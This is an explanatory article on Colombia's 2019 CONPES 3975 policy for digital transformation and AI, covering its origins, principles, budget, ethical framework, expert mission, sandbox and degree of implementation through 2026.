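# Colombia's CONPES 3975: the 2019 national policy for digital transformation and artificial intelligence, and what followed it

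## From the 2018 data policy to CONPES 3975 in November 2019

Colombia's government set out a national policy for digital transformation and artificial intelligence (AI) in CONPES 3975, issued on 8 November 2019. It was the first Colombian public policy to treat AI as a driver of digital transformation. It set 14 principles for developing AI, gave ministries and agencies a list of scheduled actions, and estimated the total cost at 121,619 million pesos, roughly US$36 million at the exchange rate of the time. The plan ended in 2022. The government followed it with an AI roadmap in 2024 and a policy for AI alone, CONPES 4144, in February 2025.

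CONPES's *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial* (2019) is less about AI than its title suggests. Its summary centres on digital transformation, with AI as a key accelerator. Much of the plan concerns electronic invoices, 5G spectrum, online government procedures and digital medical records.

### What a CONPES document is

The Consejo Nacional de Política Económica y Social (CONPES) is a council of the president and ministers that approves national policy documents. The documents are also called CONPES, followed by a number. The council that approved CONPES 3975 consisted of President Iván Duque, his vice-president and 17 ministers. The national planning department (DNP) drafts the documents and tracks what happens after they are approved. The title page of CONPES 3975 lists the DNP alongside the ministry of information technologies and communications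 (MinTIC) and the president's administrative office.

Every CONPES document describes a problem, derives objectives from it, and breaks each objective into actions. An annex, the action and monitoring plan, names the body responsible for each action and gives its dates, indicator and indicative cost. Those bodies then report their progress to the DNP.

A CONPES document directs the executive. Congress does not vote on it, and its instructions go to public bodies, not to companies or citizens. *La presencia del soft law en el derecho administrativo colombiano* (Medina González, 2016) treats CONPES documents as a form of soft law, meaning rules that guide conduct without the binding force of legislation. The wording of the 2019 text fits that description, since the council approves the policy in its closing recommendations and then "requests" (*solicitar*) that each ministry carry out its share.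 CONPES also made meeting the plan's indicators subject to available funds, so a ministry could cite a lack of money if it missed them, though it still had to report on its commitments.

### CONPES 3920 and the idea of data as an asset

The AI policy grew out of an earlier policy on data. According to Fundación Karisma's *Big data* (2022), the DNP announced in March 2016 that Colombia would join the "data revolution" with a policy due in early 2017. The council, then under President Juan Manuel Santos, approved that policy as CONPES 3920 on 17 April 2018, more than a year late.

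The 2018 policy aimed to increase the use of data by creating the conditions for managing them as assets that produce social and economic value. CONPES (2018) sought four things: more public data in digital and usable form, legal certainty about using them, people with the skills to do so, and a "data culture" among officials and citizens. The measures were mostly preparatory. MinTIC was to write standards for data quality and for the exchange of records between public bodies. The DNP was to draft a decree removing the agreements and confidentiality clauses that agencies used to delay each other's requests, and to set up an analytics team to run pilot projects. In 2017, 9.3% of public bodies had at least one project that used data, and the council set a target of 90% by 2022.

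CONPES 3920 also called for safeguards on the use of data. The data protection office of the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), the authority for competition, consumer protection and personal data, was to recommend updates to the law where new analytical methods had made it outdated. The DNP was to define the requirements for making public data projects transparent, explainable and auditable. It was also to lead working groups on an ethical framework for data, with members from business, academia, civil society and the general public. AI had a marginal place in the policy. The glossary defined it as a branch of computer science in which machines imitate intelligent behaviour, and credited it with the greatest technical advances in exploiting data.

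From 2017 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Data-Pop Alliance, a non-profit group working on data and development, gave technical support to the DNP and to iNNpulsa, the state agency for entrepreneurship. Data-Pop Alliance's *Estrategia Nacional de Big Data para Colombia* lists nine papers, two pilot projects and a training workshop. The revised versions of the two main strategy papers came out after CONPES 3920, so they were not its source. *Propuesta de una Estrategia Nacional de Big Data para el gobierno colombiano* (Letouzé, Pentland and colleagues, January 2019) diagnosed poor public data, a disjointed legal framework and scarce analytical skills, and argued that present-day AI was what people had called big data a few years before. The same team's *Propuesta de Plan de Implementación de la Estrategia de Big Data* (July 2019) goes through the actions of CONPES 3920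 and adds to them, for example by extending the planned ethical framework from data to AI. The team suggested that a data commissioner or a supervisory council on ethics could support this framework.

It is hard to tell how far this advice shaped the AI policy. CONPES 3975 appeared four months after the July paper and included an ethical framework for AI among its actions, but its bibliography lists none of the team's work. According to Data-Pop Alliance's *National Big Data Strategy for Colombia*, the president received the finished strategy in 2020, when the AI policy was already in force.

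CONPES 3975 drew more clearly on CONPES 3920. It credited the earlier policy with enabling the intensive use of data in Colombia, borrowed its definition of social and economic value, and ordered MinTIC to complete the data infrastructure that CONPES 3920 had called for. It built on the earlier policy because developers need data to build AI systems, and much of what CONPES 3920 had promised was still due when the council met in November 2019.

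### The development plan and the OECD principles

The Duque government's national development plan for 2018–2022 consists of "pacts", the seventh of which is for the digital transformation of Colombia. One track of the pact covers broadband and digital inclusion for the whole population. The other covers the use of advanced technologies, such as blockchain, connected devices and AI, to improve dealings between markets, citizens and the state. According to the council, this was the first development plan to give digital transformation a leading role. Earlier policies, going back to a "connectivity agenda" of 2000, had mostly tried to make government offices more efficient, while policies on competitiveness had given digital technology a secondary role.

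The international source was the recommendation on AI that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in May 2019. It has five principles for AI systems:

- inclusive and sustainable growth and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness and security
- accountability

The OECD principles come with five recommendations to governments: invest in research, foster a digital ecosystem for AI, keep policy agile, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally on trustworthy AI. CONPES 3975 lists only the first four. Colombia had adhered to the principles by the time the council met, but CONPES admitted that the country had not yet put them into practice and that no work was under way on specific regulation or measurement. It listed this as one of the country's problems and told the DNP to draw up a plan for following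 the OECD's recommendations.

### The diagnosis

The council based its case for acting largely on international rankings. In the United Nations index of e-government, Colombia fell from 31st place in 2010 to 61st in 2018, and from 3rd to 9th within the Americas. In the business school IMD's ranking of digital competitiveness, it fell from 49th in 2014 to 58th in 2019, out of 63 countries. The council's explanation was that Colombia had made progress, but more slowly than the rest of the world.

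In a 2017 MinTIC survey of 3,011 firms, 66% had no unit or person in charge of information technology. The most common reason, at 69.7%, was that the business did not require one. Two percent used robotics and automation. In a survey by the business association ANDI the same year, 74.1% of companies named a lack of digital culture as an obstacle and 56.3% a lack of budget. CONPES concluded from a separate study of small businesses that most were technological "unbelievers", firms that saw technology as useful for a few specific tasks at most. The council linked this apathy to weak competition, citing Colombia's rank of 110th out of 141 countries on that measure.

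The diagnosis has little evidence on AI itself. Its one comparative measure is an index of readiness for automation by The Economist and the engineering company ABB, which ranked Colombia 19th of 25 countries with 46 points out of 100. The index grades the innovation environment, education policy and labour market policy, so it measures how well a country has prepared for automation rather than how much AI it uses or builds. The council conceded that few AI indices covered Colombia. The diagnosis also gives no count of Colombian AI companies or researchers, or of the AI systems that public bodies were already running.

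The economic forecasts are weaker still. CONPES cited an estimate that AI would add US$15.7 trillion to the world economy, with gains in output of 20% for the European Union and 26% for China by 2030. For Colombia it gave a minimum annual GDP growth of 4.5% over ten years. It is unclear whether AI alone would supply that growth or whether 4.5% is the total growth rate of an economy using AI. If AI alone supplied it, output would be about 55% higher after a decade, more than double the gain forecast for China. That is hard to believe of a country the same document ranks near the bottom for digital competitiveness. The text attributes the world figure to "PWC, 2017" and the Colombian one to "CIPPEC, 2018", but neither work appears in the bibliography. The council nonetheless concluded from these numbers that no other emerging technology had evidence of comparable growth behind it.

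The council gave some attention to who might lose from automation. Citing the Inter-American Development Bank, it reported that automatable routine tasks would account for 71% of the expected change in employment by 2030, and that work machines could not take over paid 20% more per hour than work they could.

### Four objectives and 63 actions

The plan has four objectives: to lower the barriers to digital technology in companies and government, create conditions for digital innovation, build skills, and prepare the country for the economic and social changes that AI brings. It divides these objectives into fourteen lines of action. By a count of the text, it contains 63 actions, with 14 under the first objective, 19 under the second, 9 under the third and 21 under the fourth.

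The 21 actions under the fourth objective are the AI actions, although one concerns other digital technologies and several others concern AI only in part, including a general cybersecurity policy, a site for start-ups and the overhaul of a programme that supplies computers to schools. A few actions under the first three objectives also involve AI, for instance in school curricula. MinTIC led six of the 21 and the DNP five. The presidency and Colciencias, then the government's science agency, led three each, and four other bodies led one each.

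Thirteen of the 21 AI actions were due by the end of 2020, less than 14 months after the council approved the policy. They included an ethical framework, a study of AI's effect on jobs and a report on existing regulation.

### The 14 principles for AI

CONPES placed the principles in the conceptual part of the document, before the diagnosis, and left them open to revision as the technology changed. They read more like a strategy for an industry than rules for AI systems.

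Creating an AI market comes first, with Colombia to become a "laboratory" for a market of its own that includes designers, suppliers, intermediaries and consumers. The government is to favour innovations that create markets, which are expected to attract talent and prompt regulatory change. The AI market is also supposed to promote equity by reaching poor and rural people whom companies usually overlook. Credible commitments, based on agreement across sectors, are to give investors legal certainty.

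The council said that any rule affecting the development of AI must come with evidence that the state needs to intervene, and with attention to costs and benefits. It said regulators should try out new regulatory models that let them learn about the technology while entrepreneurs test their products, and that both government and business should govern AI according to risk.

A principle on data calls for large, interoperable databases and fewer unjustified barriers for developers. Data protection law is to guarantee citizens' rights "within a framework of risk management". Another principle covers both ethics and security. In it, the government recognises challenges of justice, freedom, non-discrimination, transparency, responsible design, security, privacy and human rights, and commits to developing its responses with the private sector and scientific and academic experts.

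Four principles deal with people and work: experiments in training at any age, university research that feeds the AI market, programmes to attract foreign experts, and monitoring of the labour market so that the government can design real protection for workers. Under the last two, the state should become a major user of AI and buy solutions from entrepreneurs, and Colombia should steadily exchange knowledge with leading countries and institutions.

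The text gives considerable support to the objection that this puts building a market before protecting rights. Seven of the 14 principles mention the AI market, while only one mentions human rights. Four of the OECD's five principles concern how an AI system should treat people or how its makers should answer for it. The Colombian list puts most of that into its single principle on ethics and has no separate principle on accountability. A regulator must justify a rule before imposing it, but no principle requires a company or ministry to show that a system is safe or fair before using it. CONPES 3920 had invited civil society and citizens to help write its ethical framework for data, but the 2019 ethics principle mentions neither.

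In introducing the principles, CONPES acknowledged that AI carries risks for Colombian society, including deeper inequality, and promised to balance the need to protect Colombians against the danger of excessive regulation. Following the OECD, it added that the policy would encourage innovation and trust while ensuring respect for human rights and democratic values. The council backed some of this by ordering an ethical framework and standards for including groups that AI might marginalise. A country with very little AI industry arguably had more to fear in 2019 from missing the technology than from too much of it, but that argument applies better to companies than to the state. The council wanted public bodies to become major users of AI, and people whose benefits or court files pass through such systems need protection however small the national market is. The principles give no rule for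 deciding what to do when protecting people conflicts with avoiding excessive regulation.

### The budget

The funding table shows where the money was meant to go. It breaks the 121,619 million pesos down by institution and year.

| Body | Million pesos, 2019–2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Education ministry | 55,424 | 46% |
| MinTIC | 40,239 | 33% |
| Tax and customs agency | 15,272 | 13% |
| Health ministry | 3,155 | 3% |
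| DNP | 2,386 | 2% |
| National training service (SENA) | 2,070 | 2% |
| Presidency | 1,884 | 2% |
| Justice ministry | 759 | 1% |
| National archive, labour ministry and development finance company together | 430 | under 1% |
| Colciencias, commerce ministry, spectrum agency, Bancóldex (a state development bank) | none listed | – |

Three bodies account for 91% of the total. The tax agency's share was linked to electronic invoicing and its own digital overhaul, neither of which is an AI project. The table does not break down the amounts by objective or action, so it does not show how much the government intended to spend on AI.

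CONPES told Colciencias to open a permanent funding line for AI research and development by June 2020, to plan the transfer of AI knowledge to companies, and to recruit foreign experts. The table allocates no money in any year to Colciencias or to the commerce ministry, which had seven actions to lead. The policy therefore set nothing aside for the research it required, although the figures are indicative and an agency could draw on its ordinary budget. The labour ministry had 80 million pesos, about US$24,000, for both a national study of AI's impact on employment and a reform of the law on teleworking.

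Oddly, about a fifth of the total spending, 24,398 million pesos, falls in 2019, although less than eight weeks of the year remained when the policy was approved. Ministries were probably already spending some of that money on programmes that the policy brought together.

The council set a five-year period in the summary of CONPES 3975, but the funding table covers only four years, 2019 to 2022. No action runs beyond December 2022, little more than three years after approval. CONPES 3920 also has five years in its summary and four in its table. The period for CONPES 3975 reaches five calendar years only if it includes 2023, when the DNP was due to deliver its closing report.

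## The ethical framework, the expert mission and the data protection sandbox, 2020–2022

### The ethical framework

CONPES 3975 gave MinTIC and the presidency from January to November 2020 to write an ethical framework to guide the design, development, use and evaluation of AI systems throughout the country. The framework was to follow the OECD's principles and CONPES's own 14 principles, and to cover at least justice, transparency, freedom, responsibility, inclusion and human rights. Each principle had to come with "specific and concrete mechanisms" for complying with it.

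The mechanisms were the hard part, because many sets of AI principles already existed. In their 2021 paper *The Colombian case*, Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio cite a count of more than 84 initiatives that had issued principles, and admit that nobody had shown these had much effect on practice. All three had worked on the Colombian framework, Muñoz as the president's adviser on digital transformation and the other two as co-writers.

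The presidency took charge of the ethical framework, and CAF, the Latin American development bank, commissioned a consultant to write the first draft for the presidency. The consultant was Armando Guío Español, an affiliate of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Guío Español (2020) offered the draft, *Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, as a starting point for a national conversation. It carries a notice that it does not represent the official views of the government or CAF. He limited it to the kinds of machine learning then in use because he thought that debating conscious machines or artificial general intelligence would draw attention away from algorithms that already affected thousands of people.

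Guío Español argued for starting with ethics because AI in courts, policing and finance could discriminate and infringe rights that the 1991 constitution protects, and because the pandemic might have sped up automation at workers' expense. He also argued that an ethical debate would disrupt innovation less than regulation and could build up the evidence to justify regulation later. He therefore saw the principles as a probable basis for future law.

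The framework has nine principles: transparency and explanation, privacy, human control of decisions, security, responsibility, non-discrimination, inclusion, the prevailing rights of children and adolescents, and social benefit. They have little in common with the market-oriented principles in the 2019 policy.

As CONPES had asked, each principle has three parts, which cover data, algorithms and the conduct of the people who build or use a system. Under the transparency principle, for instance, a developer explains where the data came from, reports the system's accuracy and its false positives and negatives, and publishes the team's code of conduct. Confidential business information stays private. Under the human control principle, algorithms at first only guide the person making the decision. Once the technology has matured in Colombia, systems may act with more autonomy as long as people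 can step in. Another provision says Colombia should lead efforts to avoid AI systems that present women as personal assistants.

The draft's principle on responsibility is muddled. It first holds designers, developers and users jointly liable for harm, unless the evidence clearly points to one of them. The part on algorithms then makes whoever puts the system to use responsible for its results and frees the designer of responsibility at that stage. Someone harmed by a faulty model could not tell whether to pursue the software company or the agency that used it. A non-binding text cannot create joint liability, so a court would have to base it on existing law.

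### Three versions and a disputed date

The presidency opened the draft for comment on 20 August 2020. Camacho Gutiérrez (2022), who reviewed the government's AI consultations for the digital rights organisation Fundación Karisma, reports that it closed the process on 7 October. The consultation page later showed a deadline of 11 June 2021, with no explanation of the change. The presidency received at least 273 written comments, and there were six expert round tables. Only the round table convened by the Berkman Klein Center produced a detailed summary with the number of participants, and that summary was in English.

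The science ministry, MinCiencias, which had replaced Colciencias, published a second version on 11 June 2021 and opened its own consultation. The final version is from October 2021, eleven months after the CONPES deadline.

CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), the text of CONPES 4144, gives a different date for the government's publication of the framework, March 2021. That date may refer to a "version 1" that the presidency issued sometime that year and that Camacho Gutiérrez also cites. It cannot refer to the final text, since MinCiencias was still asking for comments in June.

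Muñoz and colleagues describe the round tables as collaborative governance, in which companies, universities and civil society help set a policy's goals as well as its means. They write that the conclusions went into the framework, but Camacho Gutiérrez found no public record to verify this. The presidency answered comments in a spreadsheet, where it mostly defended the draft, thanked the sender, or accepted or rejected the point, but it did not show which comments had changed the text. It had also circulated the draft as an unsearchable scanned image. She interviewed about a dozen people, and all except the public officials felt that inviting written comments did not amount to real participation. The sample is small, but the criticism about the missing record of changes is fair and does not depend on the interviews.

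She objects to the content because the draft named no AI system in use in Colombia. One commenter asked which problems the principles would solve and what political action would follow. Later versions dropped the section on why the country needed a framework.

### Eight tools, applied to adoption interviews

The framework's answer to the demand for concrete mechanisms is a set of eight tools. Muñoz and colleagues mention a few public AI projects that could make more use of them. One belongs to the national institute in charge of adoptions, which uses an AI system in the interviews where its psychosocial teams judge whether a family or individual is suitable to adopt. The paper does not take the project through the tools, but they would work there roughly as follows:

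- **Algorithm assessment:** the institute maps how far the system complies with each principle.
- **Data cleansing:** staff look for errors and prejudice in the data, such as old interview records in which assessors marked down single applicants.
- **Intelligent explanation:** applicants get an account of the system's purpose and results that they can understand.
- **Legitimacy assessment:** the institute asks whether the system could cause harm or discrimination that would make its use unacceptable. Guío Español took this idea of legitimacy from bodies such as the World Wide Web Foundation.
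- **Definition and management of ethical risks:** the institute lists what could go wrong, for instance the rejection of a suitable family, and plans how to prevent it.
- **Internal code of conduct:** the team sets rules for its own work and publishes them.
- **Privacy impact assessment:** the institute examines how it uses intimate details about families. The draft allows the use of children's data only in activities that concern their best interests.
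- **Algorithm register:** the institute publishes a short description of the project, its ethical risks, the measures against them and against discrimination, and a contact address.

The register follows the examples of Amsterdam and Helsinki, but on a national scale. Muñoz and colleagues expected it to make sanctions unnecessary because, once every public project was visible, agencies would compete for a good reputation and citizens would question them directly. The paper is inconsistent about whether agencies have to take part. In one place public bodies "must" report their algorithms, and in another they are encouraged to. Since the framework is not binding, only the second can be right. Concern for reputation can also influence only agencies that register, so one with a doubtful system can avoid awkward questions by staying out.

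The three acknowledge other weaknesses. They cite a study by the Association for Computing Machinery that found no evidence that a code of ethics influences software developers' decisions. They concede that some of Colombia's principles are not "actionable", because they come with no method for carrying them out. By that admission, the framework fell short of the 2019 order, which had required a mechanism for each principle.

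They argue that a voluntary guide is easier to issue than binding rules, is easier to adapt as the technology changes, and does not scare organisations away from AI with the threat of penalties. They also argue that companies would be more willing to follow the guide if public bodies used it first. This was reasonable in 2020, when the government knew little about which systems its own agencies were running. But Guío Español wanted the ethical stage to provide evidence for later regulation, and agencies provide very little when they have no duty to report. A compulsory register could have gathered that evidence even if the rest of the framework had remained voluntary.

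In 2021, the presidency was also setting up an AI task force that included an ethicist. According to Muñoz and colleagues, the ethicist was to help ensure that the projects the office took part in were ethical, and could also assess risks, decide how much human involvement a system needed and monitor models already in use. This would have given the government an internal check, but only on projects that reached that office.

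The government also issued firmer instructions than the ethical framework. Presidential Directive 03 of 15 March 2021 instructed national executive bodies to document their decisions, manage risks and ensure transparency in AI projects, according to a summary by Universidad de los Andes. Decree 1263 of 2022, which has legal force unlike the framework, added guidelines and standards for public digital transformation to the main body of regulations for the technology sector. CONPES notes that these additions repeated parts of the framework.

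Even so, the council admitted in 2025 that Colombia had no tools to encourage, verify or measure the use of the framework's mechanisms. It added that the framework predated the rapid growth of generative AI. *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio (2023)*, a law article, argues that the country needs a mandatory ethical and legal framework for AI and algorithms. Experience with Decree 1263 suggests that a mandatory framework would also need someone to check compliance.

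### The expert mission

CONPES 3975 contained two orders for bringing in outside expertise. Colciencias had until August 2020 to create a "mecanismo de enrolamiento de expertos" (expert enrolment scheme) that would encourage AI experts to come to Colombia and pass on their knowledge. This included mapping foreign academic institutions as possible partners. The presidency had until October 2020 to arrange an international council within the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which is allied with the World Economic Forum. The centre's strategic committee would choose the members from a list of candidates, and the council would advise the government on policy and keep it informed about standards and initiatives abroad.

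The government launched the expert mission on 21 October 2021, and it ended in July 2022. Its closing document, *Recomendaciones para el desarrollo y fortalecimiento de la IA en Colombia* (Gómez Ayerbe, Mujica and colleagues, 2022), describes it as a way to draw up a forward-looking roadmap for AI with the help of experts. Sandra Cortesi directed the mission, and the other nine members were Lionel Brossi, Marcelo Cabrol, Alejandro Correa Bahnsen, Urs Gasser, Carol Hullin, Alejandro Jaimes, Malavika Jayaram, Riel Miller and Clara Mosquera-Lopez. The presidency's digital transformation office ran the secretariat with support from the DNP.

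The mission fits neither of the 2019 orders well. Like the proposed international council, it advised the government, but it was temporary and the presidency ran it, whereas the council would have been part of the centre. Camacho Gutiérrez still listed the council as a draft in 2022. The mission also differed from a recruitment scheme because its members gave advice for a few months and were not asked to settle in Colombia or work in its universities and companies.

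The full group met four times between November 2021 and May 2022 and worked in subgroups on three projects. The first was a learning platform to help people understand AI. The second was a policy laboratory on the future of work and gender, for which iNNpulsa and the Bogotá chamber of commerce signed a memorandum of understanding. The third was a roadmap for using AI in ecologically sustainable development. According to Gómez Ayerbe and colleagues, all three had completed a first phase by July 2022.

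The closing document also contains recommendations, though they do not commit the experts individually. The secretariat and the Inter-American Development Bank wrote the document with ideas from the members, and Guío Español again helped draft it. It begins by observing that knowledge of AI is concentrated among a few people. It says that if the government wants AI to change farming or education, farmers and students should have a say in how the systems are developed and used. The document calls for algorithmic impact assessments, which would help communities judge whether a system is acceptable, and warns that a government without such arrangements can lose track of how it reached its decisions. It also asks for training data in Colombian Spanish and the country's other languages.

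On skills, the mission welcomed a government programme that had trained 100,000 programmers but thought it too narrow. It warned that Colombian technicians might struggle to compete with their peers abroad, while the country neglected fields where it could do better. The experts saw creative work as a Colombian strength and wanted degrees such as medicine and law to include AI. They also found that most available courses assumed technical knowledge, which left few for beginners.

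The recommendations were due to feed into the development plan for 2022–2026, and a committee on the digital economy was to follow them up. The timing was poor, because President Duque left office in August 2022. Decree 2212 of 2023 changed the structure and scope of the coordinating bodies to which the committee belonged. CONPES 4144, the next government's 2025 policy, called the mission an important step, described its three projects and said Colombia should continue such work. It also covers skills, jobs and the environment, as the mission did, but these subjects are common in AI strategies, so the overlap is weak evidence that the experts influenced it.

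### The data protection sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator allows and supervises trials of a product or practice under set conditions. Under CONPES 3975, the presidency was to design a plan for technical assistance to supervisory bodies that would create sandboxes for AI. The plan was to run from January 2020 to December 2022 and define the aims of the trials, the minimum requirements and how to take part. In its closing recommendations, the council also asked the presidency to coordinate the creation of sandboxes for new technologies in general.

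The presidency responded with a conceptual model for designing AI sandboxes, which was still a draft when Camacho Gutiérrez wrote about it. Law 2069 of 2020 and Decree 1732 of 2021 set general rules for sandboxes, and Directive 03 encouraged public bodies to use them.

The SIC and the presidency's digital transformation office published a sandbox devoted to privacy by design and by default in AI projects. Privacy by design means building data protection into a system from the start, and privacy by default means applying the most protective settings unless the user changes them. Both suit AI because removing personal data from a trained model is much harder than leaving it out at the beginning.

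During the consultation, several people asked what gap in Law 1581 of 2012, the data protection law, made a sandbox necessary. The SIC replied that the law does not provide for privacy by design or by default. In Camacho Gutiérrez's view, the SIC had identified a problem but had not explained why a sandbox was the best response.

The SIC's answer also helps to show how its sandbox differed from the many that let companies try something existing rules make difficult. In one Colombian financial sandbox that Muñoz and colleagues describe, for example, institutions test deposits and withdrawals through cryptocurrency platforms. Because the law did not require privacy by design, the SIC had no rule to relax and could only see how projects coped with a higher standard. Its sandbox was closer to another that Muñoz and colleagues describe, run by Norway's data protection authority, which gives companies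 and public bodies free guidance.

The SIC ran its consultation better than the presidency had run the one on the ethical framework. Of the seven AI consultations that Camacho Gutiérrez examined, it was the only one with both an opening and a closing date announced. The SIC received 17 submissions, sorted them by topic and type of participant, held workshops with a survey, and committed to specific improvements in the final text. Still, at least 7.8% of the observations were requests for the SIC to state its objectives more clearly. Camacho Gutiérrez's review does not cover the trials themselves.

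## How much of the plan was carried out, and how far public bodies took up AI

By the end of 2021, MinTIC was late with three AI actions under CONPES 3975: standards for inclusive AI systems, trials of AI in public services, and the state's data infrastructure. These were the only AI actions listed for the ministry in DNP's *Informe sectorial del balance de cierre de gestión* (2022), a report on the technology sector written for the handover to the next government. Five other MinTIC actions on the list, under the policy's first two objectives, were up to date. These figures cover only MinTIC at the end of 2021, so they don't show how much of the whole plan, or of its 21 AI actions, was completed.

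### How the DNP tracked the plan

Every body responsible for an action had to report on it twice a year. The first cut-off was 31 December 2019 and the seventh was 31 December 2022. The DNP then had until 30 June 2023 to combine the results in a closing report. It is unclear whether the DNP published one.

The reports go through SisCONPES, an online system that the DNP has run since 2016. Martínez Mejía describes the process in *El Seguimiento de las Políticas Públicas en Colombia*, drawing on a student placement in the DNP's CONPES group. The responsible body enters its progress and spending, and DNP staff check the entry against the action and monitoring plan, which sets a starting value and yearly targets for each indicator and names a source of funds. The bodies agree to these terms before the council approves the policy.

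An action is therefore complete when it meets its indicator, and for many of the AI actions the obvious indicator is whether a document exists. By a count of the text, 12 of the 21 called for a plan, study, report, policy or set of guidelines. For instance, MinTIC had to define guidelines for data trusts, in which a trustee manages data on behalf of the people or organisations that supply them, and it could do so even if nobody in Colombia set one up.

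Even a 100% completion rate for documents would show little about how much AI Colombian public bodies used. There is still a case for tracking documents, because they are easy to verify and a ministry can promise to deliver a study but not a change in the labour market.

### MinTIC's record at the end of 2021

Across all the CONPES documents that the DNP reviewed for the technology sector, 48 of 64 actions (75%) were up to date. For CONPES 3975 the figure was five of eight, or 62.5%. The five were:

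- a national survey on digital technology
- a plan to link MinTIC's business support centres with the government's productivity programme
- draft legal texts on new technologies, including AI
- digital laboratories for particular industries
- a plan to promote technological solutions to public problems

Of the three late actions, the data infrastructure was a year overdue, the inclusion standards had just reached their deadline, and the trials in public services still had a year to run.

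The DNP's labels "up to date" and "late" are ambiguous. In the annex they appear in a column headed "reporting status", but the main text also uses them for progress in carrying out the work. An action labelled "late" could therefore be one on which MinTIC had done the work but not filed its report.

The DNP's list also leaves out half of the 16 actions that MinTIC led, by a count of the policy text. The missing eight were all due by April 2021 and include the ethical framework, so the DNP may have dropped actions from the list once it had closed them. MinTIC was done or up to date with between five and 13 of its 16 actions, depending on how many of the missing eight it had finished.

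### The other AI actions

The table covers the AI actions other than those on ethics, sandboxes, expert recruitment and the international council. A dash marks an uncertain outcome.

| What the council ordered | Lead body | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for inclusive AI systems | MinTIC | Dec 2021 | Late at end of 2021 |
| Cybersecurity policy | DNP and presidency | Mar 2020 | CONPES 3995, issued in 2020 |
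| Site for start-ups | Commerce ministry | Mar 2020 | – |
| Permanent funding line for AI research | Colciencias | Jun 2020 | – |
| Trials of AI in public services | MinTIC | Dec 2022 | Late at end of 2021 |
| Plan to transfer AI knowledge to companies | Colciencias | Mar 2021 | – |
| Study of AI's effect on the labour market | Labour ministry | Dec 2020 | – |
| Plan for training executives and technicians | MinTIC | Dec 2020 | – |
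| Training for teachers and school heads | Education ministry | Sep 2022 | – |
| Job training in programming and data analysis | SENA | Jun 2021 | – |
| Overhaul of the school computer programme | DNP | Dec 2020 | CONPES 3988, issued in 2020 |
| Work plan for the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution | Presidency | May 2021 | Centre still among the state's AI instruments in 2026 |
| Report on regulation affecting the AI market | DNP | Dec 2020 | – |
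| Data infrastructure | MinTIC | Dec 2020 | Late at end of 2021; plan issued in 2022 |
| Guidelines for data trusts | MinTIC | Dec 2020 | – |
| Plan for following the OECD's recommendations | DNP | Dec 2020 | – |
| Method for spotting important new technologies | DNP | Jul 2021 | – |

The two clearest results are further CONPES documents, though neither is chiefly about AI. The council had asked for a cybersecurity policy that would protect users of AI systems from threats such as adversarial machine learning, in which an attacker feeds a model misleading data. CONPES 3995, on digital trust and security, appears to be the response. The council had also wanted the programme that supplied computers to schools to concentrate on how teachers and pupils used them. CONPES 3988 has the title that the 2019 text had proposed for the new programme, "Technologies for Learning". The two documents made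 MinTIC responsible for another 33 actions, ten under CONPES 3995 and 23 under CONPES 3988. By the end of 2021 it was up to date with 29 of them, a much better record than on its listed AI actions.

The data infrastructure, which the council had first ordered in CONPES 3920 in 2018, took much longer. At the end of 2021 the DNP marked this action late, but it marked all six of MinTIC's listed actions under CONPES 3920 as up to date. Those six covered training, a study of skills, a shared space for testing data, a computing network and ways to encourage the use of data, so MinTIC could make progress on all of them while the infrastructure lagged.

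The government issued its data infrastructure plan in 2022, through Resolution 460 and Decree 1389. Developers of public AI systems depended on this part of the 2019 policy more than any other. In July 2025, seven years after the first order, the DNP was still writing preliminary guidance on how to structure investment projects for the state's data infrastructure.

Progress on research and training is harder to trace. Colombia Compra Eficiente, the national procurement agency, published *Diagnóstico sobre la contratación pública de soluciones tecnológicas que incorporan inteligencia artificial* (Bonilla Prieto, Saavedra Castañeda and colleagues, 2026), a study of how public bodies buy AI. The study credits CONPES 3975 with creating conditions for the adoption of digital technology, but says that limits persist in research, development and the ethical use of AI. This does not show whether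 Colciencias opened its funding line, but if it did, the line had not removed these limits.

The executive training plan was meant to cover senior public officials and the heads of the 500 largest companies. Five years after the plan was due, Marín Moreno (2025), in *Impacto de la inteligencia artificial en el empleo público colombiano*, still found gaps in skills, infrastructure, rules and institutional capacity. Marín Moreno, an adviser at the civil service department, wrote the document to help senior officials lead AI adoption, and the first phase of his proposed roadmap is changing the institutional mindset. Rapid advances in generative AI after 2022 would have required new training in any case, so the gaps do not prove that MinTIC failed to deliver its plan.

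### Digital government and the trials of AI

Most of the policy's measures for the public sector were about moving government online. MinTIC had to write guidelines by March 2020 for the digital transformation plans of national bodies, and to help bring their procedures and services together on a single state portal by the end of that year. The development plan's indicators, which the DNP reported as of March 2022, show how far this wider effort had got:

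- Public bodies carrying out their digital transformation under MinTIC's architecture rules had reached 83.3% of a target of 30, which comes to 25 bodies.
- The government had digitised or simplified 43 procedures that matter to many citizens, which met the target in full.
- Digital transactions in the country rose from 136 million in 2018 to more than 535 million in 2021.
- The number of people using the state's "citizen digital services", which include electronic identification and a personal document folder, had reached only 16.4% of its target.

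The last figure matters because other parts of CONPES 3975 relied on the same services. The justice ministry was to coordinate electronic case files for executive bodies with judicial powers, such as the SIC, which would use the services to identify users. The health ministry had until December 2022 to make medical records interoperable, so that one hospital could read a record created by another. MinTIC was to supply the basic services for this, while hospitals and clinics remained responsible for their own equipment. Few citizens had started to use the system behind these technical links, but the low number of users is not evidence that the links themselves failed.

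The council ordered Colombia Compra Eficiente, the procurement agency, to run pilots of "innovative public procurement" by August 2020 and to add new technologies to public bodies' joint purchasing agreements by September 2020. In this kind of procurement, an agency describes a problem that no existing product solves and invites companies to develop an answer. This could have suited AI, because an agency with a backlog of complaints may not know which system it needs. In 2026, however, Bonilla Prieto and colleagues reported that only about 40% of the value of public contracts passed through electronic platforms. Their study was groundwork for the legal guidelines on buying AI that CONPES 4144 had ordered in 2025, and a draft guide followed in November 2026. Agencies had therefore been buying AI for years without specific guidelines from the procurement agency.

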